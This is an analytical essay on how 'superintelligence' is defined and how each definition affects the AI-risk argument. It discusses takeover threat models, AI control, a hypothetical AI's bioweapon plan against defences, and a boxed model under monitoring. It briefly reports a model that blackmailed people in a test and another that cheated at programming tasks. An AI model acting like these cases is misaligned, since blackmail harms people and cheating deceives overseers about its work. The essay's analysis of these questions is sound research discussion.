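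The treaty's definition doesn't clearly separate these two grades. Suppose an AI plans to destroy humanity by first spending a year building a stronger AI, which then carries out the rest of the plan. If that counts as planning and executing the destruction of humanity, the weaker AI is already a superintelligence. The definition has no time limit and no rule against using a successor, so the drafters would have to add one of these restrictions to exclude the weaker AI.

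Only the last grade gives an outcome definition. A gun becomes a murder weapon when someone commits a murder with it, so a customs officer can check whether a gun is loaded but not whether it will become a murder weapon. If only an AI that had destroyed humanity counted as a superintelligence, nobody could identify one in time to do anything about it. The treaty's definition corresponds to the loaded gun. Anyone who complained that it assumes the destruction of humanity would be confusing it with an outcome definition. A probability estimated for one grade also can't be reused for another.

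### "Overwhelming superintelligence" and its rivals

Raemon proposed the name "overwhelming superintelligence" because people were already using "superintelligence" for very different things. Some meant AI overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity, while others meant models that are extremely good at certain programming tasks but still lose focus or fail when the task changes. He expected that people would soon mostly want to discuss AI that was fairly general, somewhat superintelligent and somewhat well behaved, so researchers studying it would keep calling it superintelligence. He thought it was better to give the more specific idea a clumsy name that nobody would want to borrow than to fight over a popular word.

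Raemon feared an overwhelming superintelligence partly because it would push any small flaw in its goals to an extreme. This is a prediction, not part of the term's definition, so someone could accept the term and reject the prediction. He thought everyone would probably die if somebody built such an AI without getting its goals right within a narrow margin. If he had defined the term by that outcome, he couldn't have written "probably" or made an exception for AI with the right goals.

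One participant agreed that finer distinctions are useful but saw no reason to replace a good word with the new name because of hype on social media. In this participant's view, current AI isn't superintelligent by any of the usual definitions, so the people who call it that are misusing the word.

The participant who suggested "takeover-capable AI" as an alternative thought the term refers directly to what people care about. It also doesn't imply that only a mind of a completely different order could take over. Individual humans have conquered large parts of the world, although they were cleverer than the people around them only in limited ways. This is a fair point about intelligence, but those conquerors had armies of willing followers, and an AI would have to get its supporters or machines from somewhere.

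Someone else had been using the term "independence gaining" AI for a system that could obtain energy, hardware and anything else it needed without further human help. The intelligence it would need depends on where it starts. An AI in control of a factory could become independent with less intelligence than one with hardly any connection to the outside world would need.

Buck objected that the term "overwhelmingly superintelligent" sounds like a measure of intelligence alone, although whether an AI overwhelms humanity also depends on people's countermeasures. Raemon replied that this dependence was an advantage, because people want to avoid a situation in which an unfriendly AI can overwhelm them, and they can do so either by not building the AI or by making civilisation more robust.

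But anyone planning precautions needs to know how capable the AI is. Buck believes that above some level of capability, trying to control an AI is basically hopeless. Below that level, an AI might still be able to take over, but only if the world is careless. Better security makes sense against the weaker AI but would be wasted on the stronger one, so using one name for both makes it easy to choose the wrong response.

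Raemon then explained that he meant an AI so intelligent that humanity would have to change enormously to keep up, for example by augmenting human intelligence or building far stronger systems of control. That brings his term closer to a capability definition. Buck's objection still seems right, because an AI could be highly intelligent and still unable to win, or able to win without being highly intelligent.

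### How better defences can change the label

Suppose an AI, System D, has only one workable plan for destroying humanity, which is to release an engineered disease. To succeed, it has to obtain the materials, avoid early detection and spread the disease faster than people can respond. At first it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Most people would agree that System D could destroy humanity.

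Governments then spend five years improving their checks on suppliers, their monitoring and their medicine. System D now has a 20% chance of passing each barrier, or 0.8% overall. Many people would no longer say it could destroy humanity, so it would lose the label "superintelligence" under the treaty's definition. If a later government cut the budget for these measures, System D might get the label back, even though its software and skills had stayed the same throughout. Under Bostrom's definition, its status wouldn't change, provided people hadn't become cleverer.

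Fixing humanity's defences at a certain date can make a scenario definition more stable. Genewein and colleagues did something like this when they limited their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. But an AI that could have destroyed humanity in 2025 may be no threat in 2040, and a scenario definition is meant to pick out the AI that threatens people now.

The example also shows how vague the word "could" is. The treaty doesn't specify a minimum probability, and a 0.8% chance of destroying humanity is low but still alarming. The overall risk also depends on how many plans the system has. If System D had a hundred independent plans, each with a 0.8% chance of success, and its failures alerted nobody, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 55%.

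*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over the world "very easily, via a wide variety of paths". Without that assumption, an AI that wanted power would face a harder choice, because an attempt might fail. An AI that would almost certainly win and one that would be taking a desperate gamble both count as able to overpower humanity, but they have very different incentives to try.

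At the other extreme, a definition could assume that there are no defences. The discussion notes *Superintelligence 8* describe such a threshold from Bostrom's book, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of abilities meets it if a patient, well-coordinated agent with those abilities and no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe. According to the notes, human intelligence is enough. So if a scenario definition allowed unlimited time and left out the opposition, an AI no more intelligent than we are could count as a superintelligence.

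Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and they suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Defenders may have the long-run advantage in other areas, such as computer security, but attackers could still get powerful AI before defenders have finished fixing vulnerabilities. A superintelligence might also invent entirely new kinds of weapon or psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. If so, better defences would rarely stop a very capable AI from counting as a superintelligence.

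This forecast gives a reason to think that capability would lead to power, which the introduction's evidence about exam questions did not. A sceptic can dispute the argument one technology at a time. It is fairly strong for biological weapons, where a single success might cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for weapons nobody has thought of yet, because there is little evidence either way about how well people could defend against them.

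Because this definition depends on defences, it would also be hard to enforce. A company could argue that its model isn't a superintelligence because its country has excellent security, and regulators would have to settle that dispute before they could stop a training run. A limit on computation avoids this problem, since the number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on how well the world is defended.

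### When expected feats become part of the meaning

Definitions by scenario needn't involve destruction. In April 2026, the LessWrong user RobertM argued that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "probably doesn't believe in superintelligence". For RobertM, believing in superintelligence roughly meant thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would greatly increase the ability to steer the world, and that it is practical to build such systems.

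His evidence was a series of Amodei's statements, beginning with a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy. The most discussed was from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay that described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". RobertM thought the achievements Amodei expected from this AI were much too modest for a superintelligence. RobertM had in mind things like advanced nanotechnology and Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture most of a star's energy.

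Several readers found this a strange way to use the word. One commenter thought that Amodei clearly did believe in superintelligence, since a data centre full of geniuses is much smarter than any human, and that he only expected it to solve problems more slowly. Another found that definitions from Bostrom, the LessWrong wiki and Wiktionary all meant roughly "something much smarter than we are". Many people who use the word expect superintelligence to change the world, but they don't make that part of the definition. This commenter asked why one wouldn't just say that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than RobertM does.

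RobertM answered that he was using "superintelligence" loosely, as a name for a bundle of concepts and beliefs about the world. One of these beliefs was that vast differences in intelligence can produce magical-seeming results very quickly, by getting around what look like fundamental obstacles. He claimed that people could predict Amodei's behaviour better by assuming that Amodei was much less convinced of this bundle than RobertM was. He admitted that the definition in his post didn't clearly exclude the country of geniuses, and said he would happily use a better name for the bundle if someone came up with one.

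The commenter who proposed talking about impact was right about the word, because most readers would take "doesn't believe in superintelligence" to mean that Amodei doubts whether anyone will build AI far smarter than people. RobertM had mostly found a disagreement about what such AI could achieve and how fast. Amodei has spoken of diminishing returns to intelligence, but he seems to think it can still do a great deal. In the same interview, he said that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go off to Mars, build automated factories and create a society of its own.

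Another commenter divided the possible disagreement into three parts: how intelligent AI can become, how strongly the world resists rapid change, and whether people or AI systems would choose to hold back. The commenter guessed that the two men disagreed mainly about the world's resistance. The division is useful because each part needs different evidence. For example, someone could study how long clinical trials take without having a view on the upper limits of intelligence.

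RobertM may still be right that Amodei's expectations explain Anthropic's decisions. If a company's leader expects AI to take decades to produce advanced nanotechnology, it makes sense to plan for a gradual transition. But the two parts of RobertM's definition belong to different premises of the risk argument. Premise 1 concerns whether it is practical to build such a system, and premise 2 concerns whether great intelligence brings great power. Someone can accept one premise and reject the other, so the phrase "doesn't believe in superintelligence" leaves unclear which one they reject.

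### The proposal to drop the phrase

Another forum user, 1a3orn, wanted people to stop asking whether someone "believes in superintelligence". The phrase turns many separate factual questions into a single marker of which camp someone belongs to. 1a3orn suggested avoiding the words and naming specific predictions on which the two sides differ, preferably ones that events could prove wrong.

The replies unintentionally supported the case. One person asked for another phrase for the view that an intelligence explosion will continue without slowing much after AI surpasses the top human experts, and will produce technology beyond human understanding that, in a conflict, would overwhelm any technology people could understand. A second person defended the phrase as reasonably clear, but took "superintelligence" to mean AI that can do any work a human can do at a computer, with no loss of performance.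 These claims are different, because AI that met only the second description would have enormous economic effects but could still lose a war.

1a3orn replied to the first person that a short phrase would be a bad idea because it would hide the fact that the view combines several claims. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that progress will continue past the level of top experts, a 70% chance that it will then lead to technology beyond human understanding, and a 70% chance that this technology would win a conflict. The chance of all three is about 34%, so by their own estimates the whole story is more likely false than true. They could easily overlook this if asked only whether they "believed in superintelligence".

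This is good advice for two people who are arguing and have time to spell out what they mean. It is harder to follow in a treaty, which needs a name for whatever it bans, or in a newspaper headline. The best available substitute there is to state the definition next to the word and not change it later.

### What scenario definitions are good for

The everyday word "poison" works much like a scenario definition. Toxicologists class a substance as a poison because of what it could do to a person, regardless of most of its other properties. The word is useful even though whether a given dose would kill someone depends on the person's weight and on whether there is an antidote. Toxicologists can fairly say that poisons can kill, but they can't use the definition as evidence that a particular bowl of soup contains poison.

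A scenario definition directly describes what people fear. If they fear that AI could destroy humanity, the definition is "AI that could destroy humanity." Defining superintelligence as "AI better than humans at virtually everything" describes that fear only indirectly, and may include AI that has no way to defeat humanity while excluding AI that could do so with a few exceptional abilities.

Scenario definitions also ignore irrelevant skills. Under the definition in Scher and colleagues' introduction, an AI that was better than humans at every cognitive task except writing limericks wouldn't be a superintelligence. If the agreement used that definition, a company could escape the ban by keeping its model bad at limericks. Because an AI could destroy humanity without being able to write limericks, the agreement's actual definition doesn't have this loophole.

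Some weaknesses still matter, however. The treaty's definition requires an AI that can plan, and the leading models of late 2026 are still poor at robust long-term planning. Someone assessing how close these models are to meeting the definition would have good reason to test planning before most other skills, and would also have to examine the defences a plan would have to overcome.

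## When a definition makes the argument circular or trivial

If a government replaced its definition of superintelligence overnight, every AI and every army would have the same abilities the next morning. This illustrates the criterion of conservativeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that introducing a definition can affect some facts. For example, a company might cancel a training run because a new legal definition covers it. The risk would fall because of the cancellation, and the new wording would still provide no information about what the AI could do.

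### The same risk under three definitions

An invented example makes this exact. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 80 of them, someone builds an AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. In half of those 80, the AI could overpower humanity. In 30% of the remaining 40, it does so, with catastrophic results. Assume also that no other kind of AI could overpower humanity, and that catastrophe comes no other way. Then 12 of the 100 futures end in catastrophe:

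$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.12$$

Three writers describe these futures. The first uses a capability definition and counts 80 futures with a superintelligence. The second uses a scenario definition (here, AI that could overpower humanity, one of the four grades of dangerous AI) and counts 40. The third uses an outcome definition and counts 12.

| Definition | Chance that someone builds a superintelligence | Chance that it then causes a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe |
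|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Scenario | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Outcome | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

The product is the same in every row because the writers disagree only about which futures to describe with the word "superintelligence". Doubts about the 0.5 count against premise 2 under the capability definition and against premise 1 under the scenario definition, so switching definitions changes which premise needs more support but doesn't reduce how much support the argument needs.

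The definition also doesn't determine which side has the burden of proof. Haggstrom (2017), replying to two colleagues who thought that worrying about superintelligence was a useless distraction, objected to people who take their preferred hypothesis for granted until someone conclusively proves the other one. In the example, a sceptic can't replace the 0.5 with 0 just because no one has proved that the AI would win, and a pessimist can't replace it with 1 just because no one has proved that it would lose.

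But a definition can leave out part of the risk. Suppose an AI could overpower humanity without being far better than humans at nearly everything. In 10 of the other 20 futures, someone builds such an AI, brilliant only at biology and hacking, and in 3 of those 10 it overpowers humanity. The chance of catastrophe is now 0.15. The scenario definition covers all of this risk, since 50 futures contain a superintelligence and 30% of those end badly. The capability definition still gives 0.12 because it excludes the narrower AI. That figure is correct for the AI that definition includes, but reporting it as the total risk from AI would be a mistake.

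### Mixing numbers from different definitions

The main problem arises when someone combines numbers from different rows of the table. A reader might see a forecast that people will build superintelligence with probability 0.8, where the forecaster meant AI far better than humans, and an estimate that a superintelligence would overpower humanity with probability 0.3, where the estimator meant AI that could do so if it tried. Both numbers are right under their own definitions, but multiplying them gives 0.24, twice the true risk. The calculation treats all 80 brilliant AI systems as able to defeat humanity, which drops the factor of 0.5 without any argument for doing so.

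An outcome definition makes the error worse. If a superintelligence destroys humanity by definition, the second number is 1, and multiplying it by the forecaster's 0.8 raises the estimated risk from 12% to 80% with no new information about AI.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. A sceptic might put the chance of superintelligence at 0.4, because an AI able to overpower humanity would be hard to build, and then multiply by 0.15, because even a superintelligence would probably lose a conflict and might never start one. The result is 0.06, half the true risk, because the sceptic has counted the doubt about whether intelligence is enough to win in both numbers.

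The same evidence can raise the probability of superintelligence by different amounts under the two definitions. Suppose new results in mathematics and programming persuade everyone that an AI far better than humans appears in 90 of 100 futures, up from 80. Under the capability definition, the probability of superintelligence rises by ten percentage points, from 0.80 to 0.90. Under the scenario definition it rises by only five, from 0.40 to 0.45, because half of the additional AI systems couldn't overpower anyone. Both writers now calculate a risk of 0.135. If the writer using the scenario definition also added ten points, they would get 0.15, which is too high. Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts used a capability definition, so for the same reason its answers can't serve as estimates of when an AI could defeat humanity.

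This is equivocation with numbers, and critics have accused several published arguments of equivocating with words. The error is easier to catch in numbers because a reader can point to the missing factor.

### What "could" leaves open

An ability to do harm and a tendency to do it need separate evidence. France could destroy Luxembourg, but few people in Luxembourg worry that it will. A scenario definition therefore makes premise 2 trivial but leaves premise 3 as open as before. In the numerical example, the 0.3 appears under both the capability and the scenario definition, and only the outcome definition incorporates it.

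Yudkowsky and Soares's book distinguishes the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after, when the AI "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a hostile review by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, quotes the passage at length. The passage is easy to misread. If "after" simply means the time when an attempt would succeed, then it is true by definition that an attempt would succeed. But this is only a claim about what would happen if the AI tried, and it gives no reason to think that the AI would try.

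The passage also claims that engineers must get their methods for controlling AI right on the first attempt, because they can only test them before the gap. No definition could make that claim true. Barnett and his co-authors doubt that the gap is so sharp. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but is nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in this middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. Even if AI becomes powerful gradually, there will be some first moment when a takeover attempt could succeed. The two sides disagree about how much people will have learned by then that still applies, and they can state that disagreement without using the word "superintelligence".

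Katja Grace's outline, published by AI Impacts, includes a still earlier step, the claim that a superhuman AI would be "goal-directed" at all. Grace lists reasons to expect this, such as the commercial value of systems that pursue goals and the possibility that training will produce such systems unintentionally. An AI could have every skill needed to defeat humanity but no goal that would lead it to use them. How likely that is depends on how developers train AI and what customers pay for.

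### When the argument begs the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example that closely resembles the dispute about superintelligence. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. Someone argues that capital punishment requires murdering people and is therefore wrong. The argument is valid, but by using the word "murder" it assumes an answer to the disputed question.

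The risk argument has the same fault if someone uses "superintelligence" in its scenario sense and gives a doubter no reason to accept premise 1. The encyclopedia classes this fault as epistemic rather than logical, because the conclusion follows from the premises.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument question-begging. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, compares two answers. On the objective account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without relying on the conclusion. On the subjective account, which Ritola attributes to David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, an argument begs the question if the arguer's own belief in a premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on the reasons for believing it.

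A short argument shows the difference: Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor. If a clerk has read the municipal registers and found no record that Jones ever married, the clerk's argument is a good one. Now suppose someone else decided that Jones was a bachelor from the way he looked, inferred that he had never married, and later forgot where the idea came from. This person's argument is circular, even though it uses the same words as the clerk's.

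Whether Premise 1 makes the argument circular under a scenario definition also depends on why someone believes it. One person might study how fast AI is improving at biology, how easily someone could order the materials for a disease, and how slowly governments respond to outbreaks, and conclude that people will build an AI able to destroy humanity. Another might start out certain that AI will destroy humanity and infer that someone will build an AI that can. Only the second person is arguing in a circle, although both use the same premise.

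An outcome definition fails on either account. Premise 1 becomes "someone will probably build an AI that destroys humanity", which is the conclusion. Ritola argues for keeping the objective account because people can recognise a circular argument without believing any part of it. He imagines two philosophers who don't yet believe in God and are careful not to assume that God exists, but who can still see that their argument for God's existence relies on its conclusion. Similarly, a student with no opinion about AI could see that the outcome version of the risk argument is circular.

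Sinnott-Armstrong also separates an argument from its uses, since people may use the same statements to prove something, to explain it or just to work it out. The definition in MIRI's draft treaty isn't an argument, so it can't beg the question by itself. To show circularity, a critic has to find someone who uses the definition to persuade doubters and has no other support for premise 1. MIRI's later version of the proposal does offer other support, including AI's rapid progress on exams and the claim that some technologies favour attackers. A critic may find these reasons weak, but that wouldn't show that the argument is circular.

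Triviality is easier to detect, because readers can replace the word with its definition without knowing anything about the speaker. Yudkowsky recommends this test in *Taboo Your Words*. If "human" means "mortal featherless biped", then "all humans are mortal" becomes "all mortal featherless bipeds are mortal", which is as empty as premise 2 under a scenario definition. An empty premise does no harm if the other premises have their own support. It does harm when someone treats it as a substantive claim already established and so examines premise 1 less carefully.

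### "By definition" as a way to end an argument

Yudkowsky had written against arguments of this kind long before critics accused him of making one. In *Arguing “By Definition”*, he noticed that people tend to say “by definition” when someone has just given them a reason to doubt the usual conclusion. In his example, Socrates is about to drink hemlock, which normally kills humans, but a witness has seen him in the fields with herbalists, apparently preparing an antidote. A sensible person would ask about the antidote. Someone who replies that Socrates is human, and that humans are mortal by definition, is trying to avoid considering the new evidence.

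Suppose an engineer plans to keep a powerful model on isolated computers and have a second team watch everything it does. Someone replies that a superintelligence would, by definition, find a way around this. Under a scenario definition, this reply implies only that if the plan works, the model isn't a superintelligence. Whether the plan works depends on the computers, the watchers and the model, which only the engineer has discussed.

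Yudkowsky accepts one way of inferring unknown features from known ones. Socrates speaks, wears clothes and uses tools, and hemlock has killed others who did so, so it would probably kill him too. This works because certain properties tend to occur together, whatever anyone calls them. The same reasoning applies to AI. If models that got better at programming also got better at finding security flaws, then a model that is much better at programming will probably be much better at hacking.

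But the inference gets weaker as the case becomes less familiar. Many people had drunk hemlock, but nobody has seen an AI far better than humans at nearly everything, let alone thirty of them in conflict with humanity. Anyone predicting what such an AI could do has to extrapolate from weaker models, human conquerors or animals. The inference can still be reasonable, but saying "by definition" would hide how uncertain it is.

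### Definitions that borrow a word's emotional force

A definition can also persuade people through their feelings about a word. In 1938, the philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term **persuasive definition** for a definition that changes what a familiar word describes but keeps its emotional force. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an online entry from a French research laboratory, retells his example of two people discussing a friend. One concludes that the friend lacks culture because he is poorly educated, clumsy in conversation and unsubtle. The other keeps the praise in the word "culture" but changes the standard for it, and concludes from the friend's imagination, sensitivity and originality that he has far deeper culture than most people.

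Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, gives a funnier example from the novelist Aldous Huxley, in which the brewers' idea of "true temperance" is claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. But Aberdein doesn't think all persuasive definitions are dishonest. Gandhi, for example, defined victory so that nobody has won if the defeated hate the victor. This definition would mislead few people, and it draws attention to something that matters about victory.

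Aberdein requires anyone who redefines a term to make clear which theory the new definition comes from and to justify the change. If the rest of the argument depends on the new meaning, they must also explain why it should be attached to the old word instead of a new one. Keith Burgess-Jackson had earlier proposed accepting any redefinition that was backed by a theory and only settled borderline cases. Aberdein objected that a new theory can create the borderline cases it then settles, so almost any redefinition would pass.

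The word "superintelligence" suits this kind of persuasion because it suggests both brilliance and menace. A company that applies it to a good programming model makes the model sound brilliant. A campaigner might apply it only to AI that could destroy humanity, then attack companies for saying that they are building "superintelligence". That makes the companies' plans sound menacing, though they may have meant something much less powerful. MIRI's draft treaty does well on the first part of Aberdein's test because it states its definition openly. It does less well on the second because many readers already use the word for AI that is merely much smarter than people. Raemon's term "overwhelming superintelligence" would avoid that problem.

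Stevenson also described the reverse technique, which changes a word's emotional force but not its descriptive meaning. Someone could keep Bostrom's capability definition word for word but mention superintelligence only in sentences about extinction. Readers might eventually feel they had learned something about the danger of such AI, even though nobody had given them an argument.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term **explication** for a legitimate way to change a word's meaning for a purpose, which is to keep the word's central uses and stipulate the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a phrase to describe the aim of some explications, a "good thing to mean" by a word in a particular context. The best defence of the treaty's definition is that an AI able to destroy humanity is a good thing to mean by "superintelligence" in a treaty that is supposed to prevent that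 destruction. It's a bad thing to mean in a forecast of progress in AI research, because the forecaster would also have to predict how well governments will detect new diseases.

### Whether any failure could count against the claim

In Yudkowsky's *The Parable of Hemlock* (2008), a student of philosophy says that Socrates is certain to die because all men are mortal by definition. Socrates drinks the hemlock and remains well, so the student concludes that he must not be a man. If mortality is part of the definition of "man", nobody can be sure that Socrates is a man until he dies, so the definition doesn't help predict whether he will die.

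A pessimist could protect the risk argument in the same way. If an AI tried to take over the world and failed, the pessimist could say that it can't have been a superintelligence. An outcome definition always allows this reply, so no failed takeover could count against the claim that every superintelligence destroys humanity.

Under a scenario definition, it may be correct to say that an AI that tried and failed to overpower humanity wasn't superintelligent, but the failure is still evidence about what very capable AI can do. Suppose observers thought there was a 50% chance that an AI far better than humans could overpower humanity. Suppose also that an attempt would succeed 90% of the time if the AI could, and would always fail if it couldn't. Out of 100 attempts, 55 would fail, 5 by an AI that could have won and 50 by an AI that couldn't. After seeing one failure, the observers should lower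 their estimate from 50% to 5 in 55, or about 9%.

Under a capability definition, the AI's failure is evidence against premise 2, because the AI was a superintelligence and superintelligence turns out to be less powerful than people feared. Under a scenario definition, the failure is evidence against premise 1, because AI at this level now looks much less likely to qualify as superintelligence. A pessimist who decides that the failed AI was not a superintelligence, but doesn't lower the probability that a similar AI will be one, has ignored the evidence.

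Optimists can use the same trick. Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued against the idea that a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness might do something horrible to people to carry out the instruction. He thought it would be intelligent enough to recognise this as a mistake. He anticipated the objection that he had simply redefined superintelligence as something "smart enough not to do that", which would be a "no true Scotsman" fallacy. The fallacy is named after a man who says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge and, on hearing of one who does, replies that no *true* Scotsman would. Loosemore answered that it's no fallacy if there are substantive grounds for putting a system that makes the mistake in a different category from one that doesn't. This rule is fair, and it applies equally to pessimists. They may say that a failed AI belonged to a different category if they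 can identify the difference by something other than its failure, such as poor results on planning tests before the attempt.

Some charges of unfalsifiability don't concern definitions. In the LessWrong discussion *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a reader of Bostrom's book complained that it lists many routes to extinction, so that whenever someone blocks one, another appears. A commenter replied that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways, and asked whether that makes safety engineering unfalsifiable. The reply is a good one, because evidence against any one route lowers the total risk. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the total chance of extinction is about 41%. Ruling out one route lowers it to about 34%. The complaint would be justified only if someone added a new route without evidence each time an old one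 was ruled out, to keep the total the same.

Barnett and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about the motives of AI makes no testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence and is therefore "functionally unfalsifiable". They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a real unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They compare the theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Such a plan could lead someone to share cookies, but so could many other motives, so sharing them is no reason to believe in the plan.

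The charge of unfalsifiability concerns premise 3, and its strength doesn't depend on any definition of superintelligence. It's also hard to reconcile with their point that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict it. If the theory predicts this, observations can count against it, so it is falsifiable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly told critics that their theory was compatible with new evidence all along. Readers can check this by comparing what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before and after each development.

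Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. That justifies giving the evidence little weight, but not ignoring it. They count incidents as evidence for their theory, including a model that blackmailed people in a test and another that regularly cheated at programming tasks. If such incidents make alien motives more likely, then good behaviour by a model with the same opportunities must make them at least slightly less likely, or else the theory could only ever gain support.

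An optimistic forecast about superintelligence can be as hard to test in advance as a pessimistic one. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will keep improving until it could overpower humanity, and disagree only about what it will do at that point. They may predict exactly the same events until then, in which case no earlier event could count against one forecast but not the other.

### When an ability explains something

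Some philosophers distrust words for abilities altogether, and they like to cite a joke from Molière. In his comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep, and they applaud. *Begging the Question*, an entry on a website about fallacies, gives a modern version of his answer as an example of circular reasoning, because it relies on the word "soporific", which just means sleep-inducing.

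That is right if someone offers the answer as proof that opium works. As an explanation, the answer has a little content, because it attributes the sleep to the opium and not to the late hour or a dull companion. A sceptic could test this by giving some patients a pill without opium. But the answer doesn't explain how opium works. Chemists supplied part of that explanation when they isolated morphine, and later researchers found the brain receptors that morphine attaches to.

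"The AI defeated humanity because it was superintelligent" has the same weakness under a scenario definition, since it amounts to "the AI won because it was able to win". It rules out little besides pure luck. Under a capability definition, the sentence is more informative because it attributes the victory to skills that someone could have measured beforehand. But it still doesn't explain how the AI used those skills to beat an army, which is the explanation that corresponds to the receptors.

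Biologists have faced a similar charge over "survival of the fittest". If the fittest organisms are by definition those that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive, and it can't explain why a species changed. In 1979, the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty defended defining fitness instead as a propensity: an organism's ability to survive and reproduce in a particular environment, whether or not it actually does. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has five children, the twins were still equally fit by this definition, because they had the same ability to leave offspring.

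On this view, a fitter organism can die young, so "the fitter organisms usually leave more offspring" can explain what happens in a population. Biologists can also estimate fitness without waiting to see which organisms survive. For example, birds have more trouble seeing dark moths than pale ones on dark tree trunks, so a biologist can predict that the dark moths will leave more offspring on average. If they consistently leave fewer, the biologist was wrong about the moths and can't save the prediction by calling the pale ones fitter.

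An outcome definition of superintelligence resembles the empty version of fitness, since it identifies the winners only after they have won, while a scenario definition resembles the propensity version. An AI might be able to destroy humanity and never do it, just as a fit moth might die in a storm. The ability can therefore help explain or predict a catastrophe, but only if we have evidence for the ability that doesn't depend on the catastrophe.

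Such evidence is harder to get for AI than for moths. A biologist can release a thousand moths and count how many survive, but we can't run that experiment on humanity, because there is only one. Engineers have a milder form of this problem. They can't keep adding lorries to a bridge until it collapses, so they test samples of the steel and calculate the bridge's limit from the design. The equivalent for AI would be to test its separate skills and combine the results with an estimate of the world's defences. But this would be much less reliable than the bridge calculation, because engineers have seen many bridges fail and know which parts to test.

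## Does defining intelligence as steering assume the danger?

MIRI's treaty definition explicitly mentions the destruction of humanity. The definitions in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) don't mention harm, but *Reason*'s reviewer thinks the word "steering" implies it without readers noticing.

### Predicting, steering and how to measure them

The book defines intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. It defines a superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every prediction or steering problem, except those that leave little room to improve on human performance. Noughts and crosses is one exception, because a careful adult can't be beaten at it. This definition is based on capability and compares the mind with individual humans.

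Yudkowsky and Soares explain their definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, by comparing intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but they all turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, they count anything that does the work of intelligence as an intelligence. In another supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they treat the word as a label for something nobody understands well yet. As evidence that the label refers to something real, they point out that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years, while chimpanzees won none.

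Prediction has a fairly objective measure. A system gives a probability for each thing it might observe, and a tester scores the probability it gave to what happened. But some scoring rules reward a system for overstating its confidence. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a blue sky and a 20% chance of a grey one, and the system's reward equals the probability it gave to the right answer. If it reports 80% and 20%, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If it reports 100% for blue, its average reward rises to 0.8.

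Yudkowsky and Soares recommend scoring the logarithm of the probability instead. With logarithms to base 2, the honest report scores −0.72 on average, and a report of 95% blue scores −0.92. A system that reports 100% blue scores negative infinity on a grey day. The total score is also the same whether the tester asks about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness in one question or in two. Developers already train language models with this rule.

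Steering is harder to score because two skilled minds may want different outcomes. In the supplement's example, Alice loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If they both end up with pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice badly.

A tester who knows the destination can still measure the skill. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) proposes counting how rare such a good result is:

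$$\text{power in bits} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}\right)$$

For example, a courier with ten deliveries can make them in 3,628,800 different orders. If she picks the third shortest, her choice scores about 20 bits. If she was trying to pass her sister's house at lunchtime instead, the same route might score almost nothing. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate this number exactly outside small, formal problems.

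### The accusation step by step

Spelled out, the accusation in Reason runs:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world.
2. So any sufficiently intelligent system can steer the world.
3. A system that steers the world is an agent that shapes it.
4. So any sufficiently intelligent system is a world-shaping agent by definition, and the problem of controlling its goals is a tautology instead of a hypothesis about particular designs.

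The reviewer thinks the definition wrongly merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but can't drive the car or clear the traffic. To steer, a system also needs feedback, memory, some means of acting and persistent goals.

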